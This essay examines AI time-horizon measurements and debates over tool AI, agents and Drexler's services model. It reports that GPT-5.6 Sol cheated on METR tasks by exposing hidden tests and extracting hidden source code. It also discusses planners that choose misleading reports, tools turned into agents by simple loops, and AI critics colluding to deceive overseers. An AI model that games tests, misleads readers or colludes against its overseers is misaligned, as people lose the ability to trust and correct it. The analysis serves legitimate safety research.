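Here $t$ is the time a task takes a person, $p(t)$ is the predicted chance that the model succeeds, $h$ is the 50% horizon (the value of $t$ at which $p(t)$ is one half), and $b$ is a positive number that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose $h$ is 16 hours and $b$ is 1. The model's predicted chance of success on a four-hour task is then $1/(1+\tfrac14)$, or 0.8, so its 80% horizon is four hours.

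A system with a 16-hour horizon usually finishes tasks several times faster than a person would, so the figure doesn't mean that it works unattended for 16 hours. Its success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it doesn't have a 50% chance on every 16-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

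Measurements also depend on the harness, the software that lets a model use tools. When METR (2026) moved to its larger task suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the harness.

By then the best models were close to exceeding what the test could measure. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with too little evidence to set a firm upper limit. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, and warned that measurements above 16 hours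 are unreliable with those tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem because it cheated. METR (2026) tested it in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its own basic harness. Sol's horizon depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts. Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40), discarding them gave 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

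METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The first treats a model that cheated on a task as unable to do it honestly, which may be false. The second loses all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the third is far beyond the range the suite can measure. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the post, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

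The cheating matters more to the axe analogy than the time horizon does. In one task, Sol put code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. An axe can slip, but it can't get the result by a method the task forbids. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the behaviour may partly reflect the test.

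The horizons are good evidence that $M$ is well above zero for software work once a person has set the task. They do not show whether such a system would ever find tasks on its own.

### Longer tasks and messier ones

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next set of measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand and come without an uncertainty interval, so they are a rough guide.

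The update also included work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably partly because they are trained with reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer.

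Astra's time horizon is much shorter when it can't write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at probably 15 to 40 minutes under that restriction. The tasks are different from METR's, so the ratio of the two figures isn't meaningful, but a good part of what the model can do evidently depends on written reasoning.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real work. OpenAI and Google have released data on the tasks their staff give to models. From that data, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

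Some of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even a full tenfold correction would leave a factor of three or four, and Naam has already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. The comparison is loose, because it sets an extrapolated horizon against real tasks that nobody chose for a test. Still, it is a good reason not to think of Astra as a colleague who can be left alone for a week. A researcher who wants four successes out of five would have to hand over work in pieces of about 15 minutes, which is much closer to using a tool than to hiring a woodcutter.

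### Why there may be no single scale

The results were a working week on one set of tasks, a quarter of an hour on another and no useful evaluation designs, so it is hard to say how capable these systems are overall. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that this question has no good answer. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and no natural way to list them or decide how much each should count. One scheme might give a system an overall score of 3.56, and an equally reasonable one might give a very different score. They add that "human level" is a poor reference point because it reflects what one species happens to be good at.

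They call AI "strange intelligence" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike ours. On this view, a ridiculous mistake doesn't prove that a system is generally stupid, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't prove that people are. Nor does brilliant performance on one kind of test prove that the system is good at anything else.

The best reply is that abilities may be correlated in practice. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and Naam describes a rule of thumb that each five-point increase goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. A number that predicts results on another test can't be entirely arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this, since they say a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. The disagreement is partly about which tasks the correlations hold for. They seem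 fairly strong among language models on tasks with checkable answers, but Naam's data suggest they are a poor guide to everyday research work.

If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, there is no overall level of intelligence at which a machine stops being like an axe. The same system might work on a programming task for days without help but need a person's help at every step of choosing a research question. One therefore has to compare $M$ and $B$ separately for each kind of work.

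### Chess with and without a person

People have compared the person, the machine and the pair for longer in chess than in any other task. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. The following year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with a computer available to each player. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but the match with computers ended 3–3. In a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books, Kasparov explained that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics, which means the uplift was larger for the weaker player.

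In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which anyone could enter with any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. According to Kasparov, teams of people and computers also dominated the strongest computers playing alone, so $B-M$ was clearly positive. The amateurs understood chess much less well than the grandmasters, and Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at getting the computers to examine the right positions deeply.

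That advantage has very probably gone, at least at normal playing speeds. Engines are far stronger than they were in 2005, and a person who overrules one will usually make the move worse. A person is most likely to still add something in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the main international federation allows engines. But nearly all top-level correspondence games now end in draws, so even if a player sometimes improves on the engine's choice, doing so rarely wins the game.

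In 2005 a person working with a chess engine could make the difference between winning and losing, but today that person usually does best by not intervening during the game.

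## Tool AI: a planner that advises and leaves the acting to people

A chess engine can choose every move while a person moves the pieces. Holden Karnofsky, who used the engine Rybka as one example, wanted to keep this arrangement for machines that can plan far more than a chess game. He predicted that the first very capable AI systems would probably be advisers, and he recommended this approach because he thought it would be safer for people.

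Karnofsky developed the idea while he was assessing the Singularity Institute as a charity. The institute, a small research group, hoped to work out how to build a "Friendly" AI, an agent with goals that would be safe for humanity. Karnofsky argued about this by phone and email for six weeks with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn thought the institute's work was urgent, but Karnofsky suspected that it was preparing for the wrong kind of AI.

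Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, then made the argument in public. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and conceded that the institute had not written a clear answer to the part about tools, though he seems to have thought that part was mistaken. A forum user reposted that part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* so that it could be discussed separately.

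### The planner, line by line

In one of the emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky wrote the planner out as pseudocode, a sketch of a program that leaves the difficult parts unwritten. It has six steps:

1. `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky assumed it would understand what people want about as well as a person does.
2. A `foreach` loop takes the possible actions one at a time from a list fixed in advance.
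3. `prediction_function($action,$data)` works out what would happen if someone took the action. The data are also fixed, though there is more of it than any person could process.
4. `utility_function($action_outcome)` gives the predicted outcome a score.
5. An `if` statement compares this score with the best so far, and if the new one is higher, the program stores it along with the action.
6. `report($leading_action)` shows the user the winning action. It breaks the action into parts and displays predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

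The first five steps amount to one formula:

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;U\big(f(a,D)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the list of possible actions, $D$ the data, $f$ the prediction function and $U$ the scoring rule. The "arg max" picks the action with the highest score. The 2012 essay calls this score $P$. An agent would carry out $a^*$, while the tool displays it along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that scored well. In Karnofsky's view, only the prediction function had to go beyond what people and computers could do in 2011.

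Karnofsky's everyday example was Google Maps. A driver enters a destination, and the software scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. If the driver dislikes it, he can change the settings and look at another. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* accepts that a utility function could be fitted to the software's behaviour afterwards, as it could to any behaviour, but argues that no single quantity drives the software as a whole. The software may rank a bad route first by mistake, but it has no reason to trick the driver into taking it.

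Karnofsky also told Tallinn that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless somebody connects it to one, and he called making that connection neither easy nor tempting. The example has aged badly, since Google had announced the driverless-car project that later became Waymo in October 2010.

### Whether a tool is an oracle

In 2011 Karnofsky described his planner as a form of oracle. By 2012 he thought it was important to distinguish tools from oracles, because he had found that people who wrote about oracles usually meant one of two things. Some meant a dangerous agent locked in a box and made to answer questions. Others meant an AI system with a carefully designed goal of answering helpfully, which he thought might be as hard to design as a Friendly goal. His tool had no goal. It followed an instruction to calculate and then an instruction to display. Neither instruction was to maximise anything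 in the world, so he regarded talk of what the tool "wants" as a category error.

Karnofsky's planner is an oracle if an oracle is any system whose only output is answers. His distinction is still useful, but it separates oracles with a persistent goal from those without one.

The proposal depends on separating scoring from acting. Karnofsky said he suspected, without high confidence, that intelligence involves considering several actions and scoring each before taking any of them. If programmers can find where in the code the scoring ends, they can display the results there instead of writing instructions to act. He challenged the institute to name a way of building general AI that would let people design its goal by hand but wouldn't let them replace the acting with a display. Copying a human brain without understanding it doesn't meet the challenge, because it would rule out a hand-designed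 goal as well as the tool.

This is a good argument against the institute as it was in 2012. But developers went on to use methods that give them neither a hand-designed goal nor a visible boundary between scoring and acting. Karnofsky had doubted that trial and error could produce general intelligence, since the program would need a perfect simulation of the real world to practise in. He added that people had written the strong chess programs, which hadn't taught themselves from the rules. DeepMind's AlphaZero did teach itself chess from the rules in 2017, and today's language models also learn most of what they can do. Scoring and acting are still separate outside the model, because it returns text and the surrounding software determines whether anything happens as a result. But nobody wrote the steps inside the network, so nobody can point to a line of code where scoring stops.

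### An invented example: three plans for a flood

Suppose a town council asks a planner how to protect the town from a river. The request becomes a simple score, the number of properties in the town that a plan would save from flooding over the next ten years. The planner considers three plans, and its prediction function covers the whole valley.

| Plan | Properties saved in the town (the score) | Extra properties flooded downstream | Net number saved |
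|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the embankment | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Restore the marsh upstream | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Widen the drains | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The report puts the embankment first. It gives the plan's score of 90, its cost, the months of roadworks, and the two other plans with their scores. It leaves out the 70 properties downstream because the report function shows only what happens inside the town. The councillors read the report carefully and choose the embankment, although it is the worst of the three plans if you count the village downstream.

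The program involved no deception. An agent with the same score would have built the same embankment, so asking the council made no difference. It could have mattered if a councillor had thought to ask about the village, since the answer was already available from the prediction function. Karnofsky's interface allows such questions, which is the advantage he claimed for it.

One can put the advantage in a short formula. Suppose the top-ranked plan is harmful in a fraction $h$ of cases, and the people who read the reports catch a fraction $q$ of the harmful plans. An agent carries out all of them, while with a tool the fraction of cases that end in harm is

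$$h(1-q)$$

If $h$ is 5% and $q$ is 90%, harm falls from one case in 20 to one in 200. In the flood example, $q$ was zero for any harm outside the town. Several objections to tool AI are reasons to expect a low $q$ for the plans that matter most.

### Objections to the design

Tallinn worried most about the prediction function. He called it a "rug" under which Karnofsky had swept every potential problem, because if the planner is a full general intelligence, the function has to contain nearly all of that intelligence. He asked what would stop powerful parts of the system from seizing more computing power to answer an extremely hard question, such as whether P equals NP, an unsolved problem in computer science.

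Karnofsky replied that people estimate the consequences of actions without performing them, and that a computer can do the same. The function takes in data and a proposed action, applies a complicated formula and returns a prediction. He couldn't see at which step the computer would interfere with the world. His only answer to the question about P and NP was that it seemed a reasonable test for someone worried that their oracle was unsafe.

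Others objected that good predictions need new data, and that collecting data is a kind of action. Karnofsky proposed keeping the data fixed, or at most allowing a few simple and safe ways of getting more. If the planner needs other data, it can recommend collecting it and explain why. Developers could later remove some human checks, once experience had shown that the steps they covered worked as intended. This is sensible engineering, but each check they remove makes the tool slightly more of an agent.

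Much of the correspondence was about self-improvement. Tallinn expected developers to use early versions of a system to write later ones, so that its abilities might grow beyond anyone's control. Karnofsky thought developers could ask the planner for improvements and review them, or run an automatic process that stopped after a set number of rounds and delivered a new tool. He also doubted that improvement would be easy. He expected the prediction function to imitate the human one, a product of millions of years of trial and error, so even a very intelligent machine might struggle to improve on it. Tallinn replied that evolution had worked with unsuitable materials and had selected for the survival of genes rather than good thinking. Karnofsky conceded some of this and put a substantial probability both on improvement being hard and on its being easy.

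Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had argued before 2012 that a machine that only answers questions still needs goals to decide how to think. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes the passage and finds it vague. Yudkowsky's longer reply in 2012 was more specific. He called the proposal a planning oracle and identified four parts of the pseudocode that nobody knew how to write: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, searching for plans and explaining the result.

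The loop over all possible actions can't run as written, because there are too many plans to check. A plan with 20 steps and ten options at each step has $10^{20}$ versions, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years. Google Maps doesn't check every route either. Any real planner has to use shortcuts that find some plans more easily than others, so its recommendation depends on those shortcuts as well as on the score. Yudkowsky added that researchers needed about 30 years to find a program that could solve any position of Rubik's Cube in 20 moves or fewer, and that they did it by inventing new methods. A planner that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own code, which is very different from running a copy of the human predictor on better hardware.

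The explanation is also difficult, because people may be unable to follow or check it. The full explanation of why Deep Blue chose a move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky's other example was a planner that recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, when no person can check how the protein will fold. The planner could be required to make its plans understandable, but then somebody has to define "understandable" precisely enough for a program to search for plans that fit the definition.

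Yudkowsky accepted that a planning oracle might turn out to be the best design, and that leaving out self-modification would remove one of the difficulties. But he denied Karnofsky's claim that a tool would make the institute's research irrelevant, because he thought building the tool safely would need nearly the same specialists. He seems right about this if the four missing parts are as hard as he thought, and Karnofsky's pseudocode gives no reason to think they are easy.

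### Reporting a plan and choosing what to report

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, focused on the last line of the program. In *Tools versus agents* he pointed out that people won't be able to judge a very capable planner's best plan in its raw form. It may be a long list of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory and sending a certain email to a politician. People have to rely on the planner's summary, so the planner needs criteria for a good one. Armstrong argued that these criteria serve the same role as an agent's utility function, and that mistakes in them are as dangerous.

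If a summary counts as good when people in the future agree that it was, then a plan that changes their minds by force until they agree would meet the criterion. A supposedly objective definition has a similar weakness, because whatever it leaves out can disappear from the plan without anyone noticing. The flood report had this fault on a small scale. To fix it, someone has to decide that the village matters, which is a value judgement whether it goes into the score or the summary.

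Armstrong noted that Karnofsky's own method can't settle the criteria for a good summary. The tool could list several summaries and let people choose among them, but people can't tell which is better unless they already know what the summaries describe. Armstrong thought practice on toy problems and spot checks would help somewhat, but would leave a tool only slightly safer than an unrestricted agent.

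There is a more basic ambiguity, which a commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* identified. The prediction function might work out what happens if people carry out an action, or it might work out what happens if the program outputs that action. The second prediction includes how people react to reading the report. A designer who wanted the best results could then make the program choose the report itself by its effects:

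$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\;U\big(g(r,D)\big)$$

Here $r$ is a possible report and $g$ predicts what will happen if people read it. This program only displays text, but it is an agent whose actions are texts. It will choose a misleading report if that would lead to a higher score.

Karnofsky's program doesn't do this. It finds the best action first and then describes it by a fixed routine. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* similarly argued that the tool tries to report correctly which plans score highest and doesn't try to bring about a high score. So Armstrong's most alarming cases, in which the planner seduces its readers, depend on a feature that Karnofsky left out. That feature is hard to keep out, because a developer who rewards a system for reports that users approve of is selecting reports by their effects on readers, perhaps without intending to.

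Armstrong had another argument that doesn't depend on dishonest reports. If the planner predicts that people will abandon a plan halfway, it will score that plan low, because the plan won't reach its goal. This rules out some horrific plans, such as killing named people one after another, since the users would notice after the first few deaths. But it also favours plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

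His later post, *Tools want to become agents* (2014), extended this to the planner itself. A good plan uses all the user's resources, including the tool itself, a very capable AI system. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. A less explicit plan might have the same effect by having people consult the tool at every step and follow its advice.

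The argument doesn't require a motive, despite the word "want" in the title. In the flood example, a fourth plan might be to connect the planner to the river's sluice gates so that it could adjust them every minute. That could easily save more properties than the embankment, and if it did, a planner that only compares scores would rank it first.

Commenters on the post were sceptical. One pointed out that Google Maps doesn't give you the route to Timbuktu when you ask for Tunbridge Wells, and argued that a tool told to do a finite task and stop wouldn't create an agent that carried on. Armstrong answered that an instruction to stop calculating doesn't limit what the plan does afterwards. But he admitted that he could show the effect only in an artificial case, and that the real question was how far it generalised.

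Even if it does generalise, somebody still has to connect the sluice gates. The design puts the plan at the top of the list, but the tool becomes an agent only if a user follows that plan.

### Objections about the users

Tallinn had raised the same possibility three years earlier, without supposing that the tool would recommend it. He imagined someone writing a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the planner for the next action and then carries it out. In his example, the program keeps querying the planner about which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Together the two programs would be an agent, even though the planner would only be answering questions.

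Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely" when asked whether this extension was easy. He thought a program that could only send data might achieve less than a well-funded person with a body. The loop in which a harness calls a language model is much like Tallinn's master program. Companies also train models to work well in a harness, so the loop is only part of what makes an agent. But Tallinn was right that the owner of a tool can turn it from an adviser into an agent by writing a small piece of ordinary software.

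A user can also do great harm without any master program, as Karnofsky acknowledged. He told Tallinn that the planner would be enormously dangerous because it would help people get whatever they wanted. He worried more about someone using it to take over the world than about it acting on a goal of its own. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people impose checks and balances. He claimed that a tool would remove the danger of a machine competently pursuing the wrong aim, not that it would prevent misuse.

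Careless users are also a problem. One commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* rewrote the pseudocode as a joke in which a user asks for peace on earth, the program tells him to press Enter, and two years later only crickets are left. The user's approval is hardly a check if the program's report reduces a plan to a single keystroke.

Some people told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway to overtake their rivals. He replied that a programmer reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would probably ignore any theory of Friendliness too, and that security measures to stop such people would be more useful than the theory. This is a reasonable answer to the institute, but it doesn't show that tools would outcompete agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on gwern.net that credits Karnofsky with the idea of tool AI, develops the argument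 from competition.

### How likely the whole picture was

Near the end of their correspondence, Tallinn summarized Karnofsky's position as he understood it: Karnofsky was at least 99% sure that the first general AI would be a planner of this kind, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a general AI of another kind, all three together. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his view but might be close enough. Tallinn himself put the probability of all three below 10% because so many things had to be true, and probably below 1% once he considered other evidence.

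If the three conditions were independent, a joint probability of 99% would require each to be about 99.7% likely, which is a lot of confidence to have about how people will use a new technology. Tallinn's figure of 10% also needs defending, because it would require each condition to be only about 46% likely. The conditions probably aren't independent, though, since developers cautious enough to build an adviser are more likely than others to leave it as one. Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed that their main disagreement was about the probability of this scenario. Karnofsky thought they differed largely over how people would behave and how to reason under uncertainty, and not much over programming.

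Karnofsky continued to defend tool AI after Yudkowsky's reply. He said that he couldn't read the internal calculations of Google Maps but its map made them usable, and that software developers had solved this kind of problem many times. Yudkowsky answered that the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms, and that finding out why it recommended a film would be much harder. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of finding out.

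He conceded it was plausible that general AI would need a substantially different approach from normal software, though he still didn't see why developers would have to prove a system safe before running it. Tool AI was only one of his objections to the institute. He wrote that even if tools were no safer, there might be safer approaches the institute hadn't thought of.

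## Objections to the services model

Karnofsky's planner was a single system. In Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services, general capability comes instead from many bounded services, including services that develop new ones, without any single general agent. The model depends on four premises:

- tasks divide into services that together work about as well as a single system would;
- the services stay separate after people connect them;
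- nobody has a strong reason to build the general agent anyway;
- machines can automate research, including research on AI, without a general agent.

Critics disputed the first three within months of Drexler's 2019 report. The fourth was hard to test then, but there is some evidence now.

### Whether tasks divide cleanly

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing his objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), on the blog Thinking Complete. He accepted much of the model and thought services could well replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs long before anyone built a single superhuman system. For example, a program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do. His main objection was that powerful services are hard to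 make safe even individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo used the writing of his own post as an example of a task that doesn't divide into separate services. He worked from an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations, essays and much background knowledge, and which kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how to split this work between a service that understands ideas and another that writes essays, because the first would have to pass on nearly everything it knew, and do so again after every paragraph.

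Ngo allowed that a general AI might have modules inside it, but he doubted that it could compete if people had to specify, or even understand, what each module does and how the modules exchange information. People don't know the best way to divide up thinking, and networks that learn their own internal representations already do better than those with hand-made ones. But if the divisions don't have to make sense to people, the word "service" stops meaning much. Ngo pointed out that one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would still be unsafe in all the usual ways.

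The economist Robin Hanson collected the early criticism in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He quotes the safety researcher Rohin Shah, who wrote a long summary and assessment of Drexler's report. Shah argued from the history of deep learning. Engineers used to assemble vision and language programs from separate parts, then found that one network trained "end to end", from raw input to final result, did better. Shah expected services to come first, because structured systems are available sooner and need less computing. But he also expected a single general agent to do better at most tasks once somebody could build one.

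Shah later refined this objection, arguing that for each task there is some amount of data, computing and network size beyond which a single network does better than an assembled system, and that this amount is larger for harder tasks. At any given time, people would therefore use assembled systems for the hardest feasible tasks, as Drexler's model predicts, but single networks would gradually take those tasks over, contrary to the model.

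Drexler answered that training end to end makes sense for a single task but not for a broad collection of tasks. Organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have few direct connections, so merging them gains little, and separate skills are easier to train and reuse. He also argued that a general agent needs some mechanism for joining its skills, and that the same mechanism could join separate services where people could observe it.

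Language models count against the first of these answers. One network trained on general text can translate Greek, explain a chemical synthesis and write software, and developers now turn it into specialised services by prompting or further training. Drexler accepted in 2023 that this weakens his case that a general agent would be more complicated than a set of services, though he didn't think it settled the matter. He could still reply, correctly, that people mostly give these models one bounded job at a time, but that limit comes from how people use the model, not from how it is built. The same network can take on an open-ended job if somebody changes the prompt and the software around it.

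Ngo's position has not become closer to Drexler's. When the blogger Scott Alexander described Ngo's position as similar to the services model, Ngo corrected him, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 208* printed the correction. Ngo wrote that Drexler's main concern is modularity, whereas he himself expects unified systems without modules.

### How large the lumps will be

Hanson thinks this dispute resembles an old one about the size of firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end with a few giant companies, and many people still find that plausible. But according to Hanson, most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would become huge.

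Economists call the choice between doing work in-house and buying it from outside "make versus buy". A firm tends to do work itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. It buys other things from outside. An airline, for instance, might plan its own routes but buy its meals from a caterer. Where neither condition applies, smaller firms are usually more efficient.

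Hanson uses "lump" to mean a wide set of tasks that one system does much more efficiently than several could. He observes that Drexler and his critics agree that people can see and control the interfaces between services more easily than their insides. They disagree about how big the efficient lumps are, and whether any will be wide enough to be frightening if it had the wrong values. Hanson expects fairly small ones. He compares belief in a single structureless AI to the mistake of beginning programmers who overestimate how easily they can write a large program without structure. He says anyone who fears large lumps should start with the policies that favour large technology firms, such as fixed costs of complying with regulation, or taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them.

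This framing is useful because it replaces a choice between one agent and many services with a matter of degree. It also helps explain Ngo's example, since a changing impression of somebody's ideas is very hard to write into a contract.

The comparison with firms may not carry over well to AI, though. Large firms suffer from slow communication and layers of management. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AI agents can exchange information very quickly, may be copies of one model, and can all deal directly with a single coordinator. If so, these problems would limit AI systems less than firms, and the most efficient size for an integrated AI system could be larger than the history of business suggests.

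### What services become when people connect them

Suppose that tasks do divide and that every service is bounded. The services might still behave like an agent once they work together. Drexler's answer is that a group of rational systems need not act like one rational system, and a small invented example supports him. Three services advise a city on its transport budget, and each ranks the options consistently:

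| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buses | Trams | Cycle lanes |
| B | Trams | Cycle lanes | Buses |
| C | Cycle lanes | Buses | Trams |

If the city compares the options in pairs and goes with the majority, buses beat trams, trams beat cycle lanes, and cycle lanes beat buses, each by two to one. A utility function $U$ that matched these choices would need

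$$U(\text{buses})>U(\text{trams})>U(\text{cycle lanes})>U(\text{buses})$$

which is impossible. Each service maximises something, but the three together don't.

But the example depends on the voting rule. If the city lets service A make the final choice, the cycle disappears and the whole system acts on A's ranking. So whether a group of services is equivalent to a single agent depends on how people arrange the services.

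Ngo expected something like service A to appear. Somebody has to choose and combine the right services for each new task, and he thought that an "overseer" service able to do this for arbitrary tasks would need a broad understanding of the world. It would also have to keep working for as long as its plans took, so it might not have a natural stopping point. If it were goal-directed, it could use all the other services for its goal. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of bounded services too, which would return them to their disagreement about whether a system divided in this way can compete.

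Bounded services can together pursue a long-term goal even without an intelligent overseer. For example, a planner could work for an hour and return a plan, and an executor could take a plan, carry out the next step and stop. Both are services by Drexler's definition. A few lines of ordinary code, much like the "master program" that Jaan Tallinn described to Karnofsky, could call them in turn and keep the combined system working towards one goal for years.

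The best reply is that the long-term goal is in the plan rather than inside either service. People can read a plan and reject it, but they can't do that with any goals a trained network may have learned. This is an advantage only if the planner writes plans that people can understand and someone reads them. A developer in a hurry could have the planner write only for the executor.

#### A general intelligence made of parts

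Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind credit Drexler with the idea that very general abilities could come from many limited systems. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task people can routinely do. Their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that this ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

In one example, four agents together produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. The first agent receives the request and sends the second to search for news and company filings. The third extracts revenue and income from the filings, and the fourth writes and runs code to find the trends. The first then puts the results together.

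A general system could emerge without anyone planning it. According to Tomašev and colleagues, it might build up slowly as agents with new skills join the network, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks. There might be no central coordinator, since agents could find one another and buy the skills they lack. The network might also set the objectives itself and hire human experts for narrow jobs or physical work, which would make people more like its tools.

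This would be hard to notice, because developers normally test one model at a time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems, across a wide range of subjects, that no member can solve alone. They also suggest tracking how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents settle into permanent clusters that exchange large amounts of information. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, describes the same gap between verifying each agent and ensuring that the whole system is safe.

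Part of the argument for the hypothesis is already out of date. In 2025 Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models' time horizons on software tasks were below three hours. METR's estimates for the best models are now far higher, and one agent with the right software could probably write the whole financial report. A patchwork becomes less necessary as single systems become able to do more. The economic argument for a patchwork holds up better, because many customers will keep choosing a cheap specialised model when the best one costs far more than the task is worth.

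The report example shows that a group can have an ability its members lack, but not that the group has a goal. Tomašev and colleagues cite philosophical work on corporations, which holds that a group can have beliefs and motives distinct from those of its members. But a corporation has a constitution, a board and people who want it to succeed, and whether a market of agents would develop anything similar by itself is an open question. The paper supports Drexler's claim about where general ability could come from, but it also gives some reason to doubt that checking each service separately would make the whole system safe.

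As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose that the agents trade inside controlled markets, away from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and a person would verify their outputs before they affected the real world. Market rules would be one layer of protection, along with safety work on each agent, monitoring and regulation. They say the layers together would be robust if their failures are mostly uncorrelated, but systems that cooperate to deceive people would break that condition.

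### Whether services would collude

Drexler wants services to check one another's work, with some proposing plans and others criticising them. An obvious objection is that very capable systems might agree among themselves to mislead the people they work for. Drexler's reply, which he developed in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion*, is that intelligence alone doesn't produce collusion. Systems can collude only under certain conditions, and developers can set up the opposite ones:

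- The systems differ in what they can do, what they know and what role they have.
- Several of them compete to propose solutions.
- Several others compete to find flaws or misleading claims in the proposals.
- The critics have no memory of earlier rounds.

Competition makes collusion harder because a deceptive proposal gets through only if every critic stays silent, and each critic does better by exposing it. Colluders usually get around this by relying on each other to return favours, as two traders do when they fix prices for years, but a critic without memory can't return a favour or count on one. Differences between the systems make it less likely that they have learned the same habit or signal without people knowing.

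The value of differences is easy to calculate. If each critic catches a misleading proposal with probability $q$, and $k$ critics fail independently, all of them miss it with probability

$$(1-q)^k$$

If four critics each have a 70% chance of catching a problem, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four miss it is $0.3^4$, or about 0.8%. But if the critics are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they all miss it together, and the chance is still 30%. This can happen without collusion.

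Drexler's conditions may conflict with how companies build these systems. Tomašev and colleagues consider it an advantage that AI agents may be copies of one base model, because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. This is a drawback for anyone who relies on the agents to check one another. Drexler has replied that developers can make copies differ through further training and different prompts, and that memory and communication between models are optional. Both are optional for a panel of critics that judges one proposal at a time, but a group of agents that runs a project for months needs them. His argument is therefore much stronger for AI that gives advice than for a network of services that does the work.

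### Who would want the general agent

Scott Alexander explains in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) that Drexler assumes somebody will eventually build a dangerous agent, if only for fun. Drexler hopes that by then people will have extremely capable services that can notice the agent, plan a response and help to contain it.

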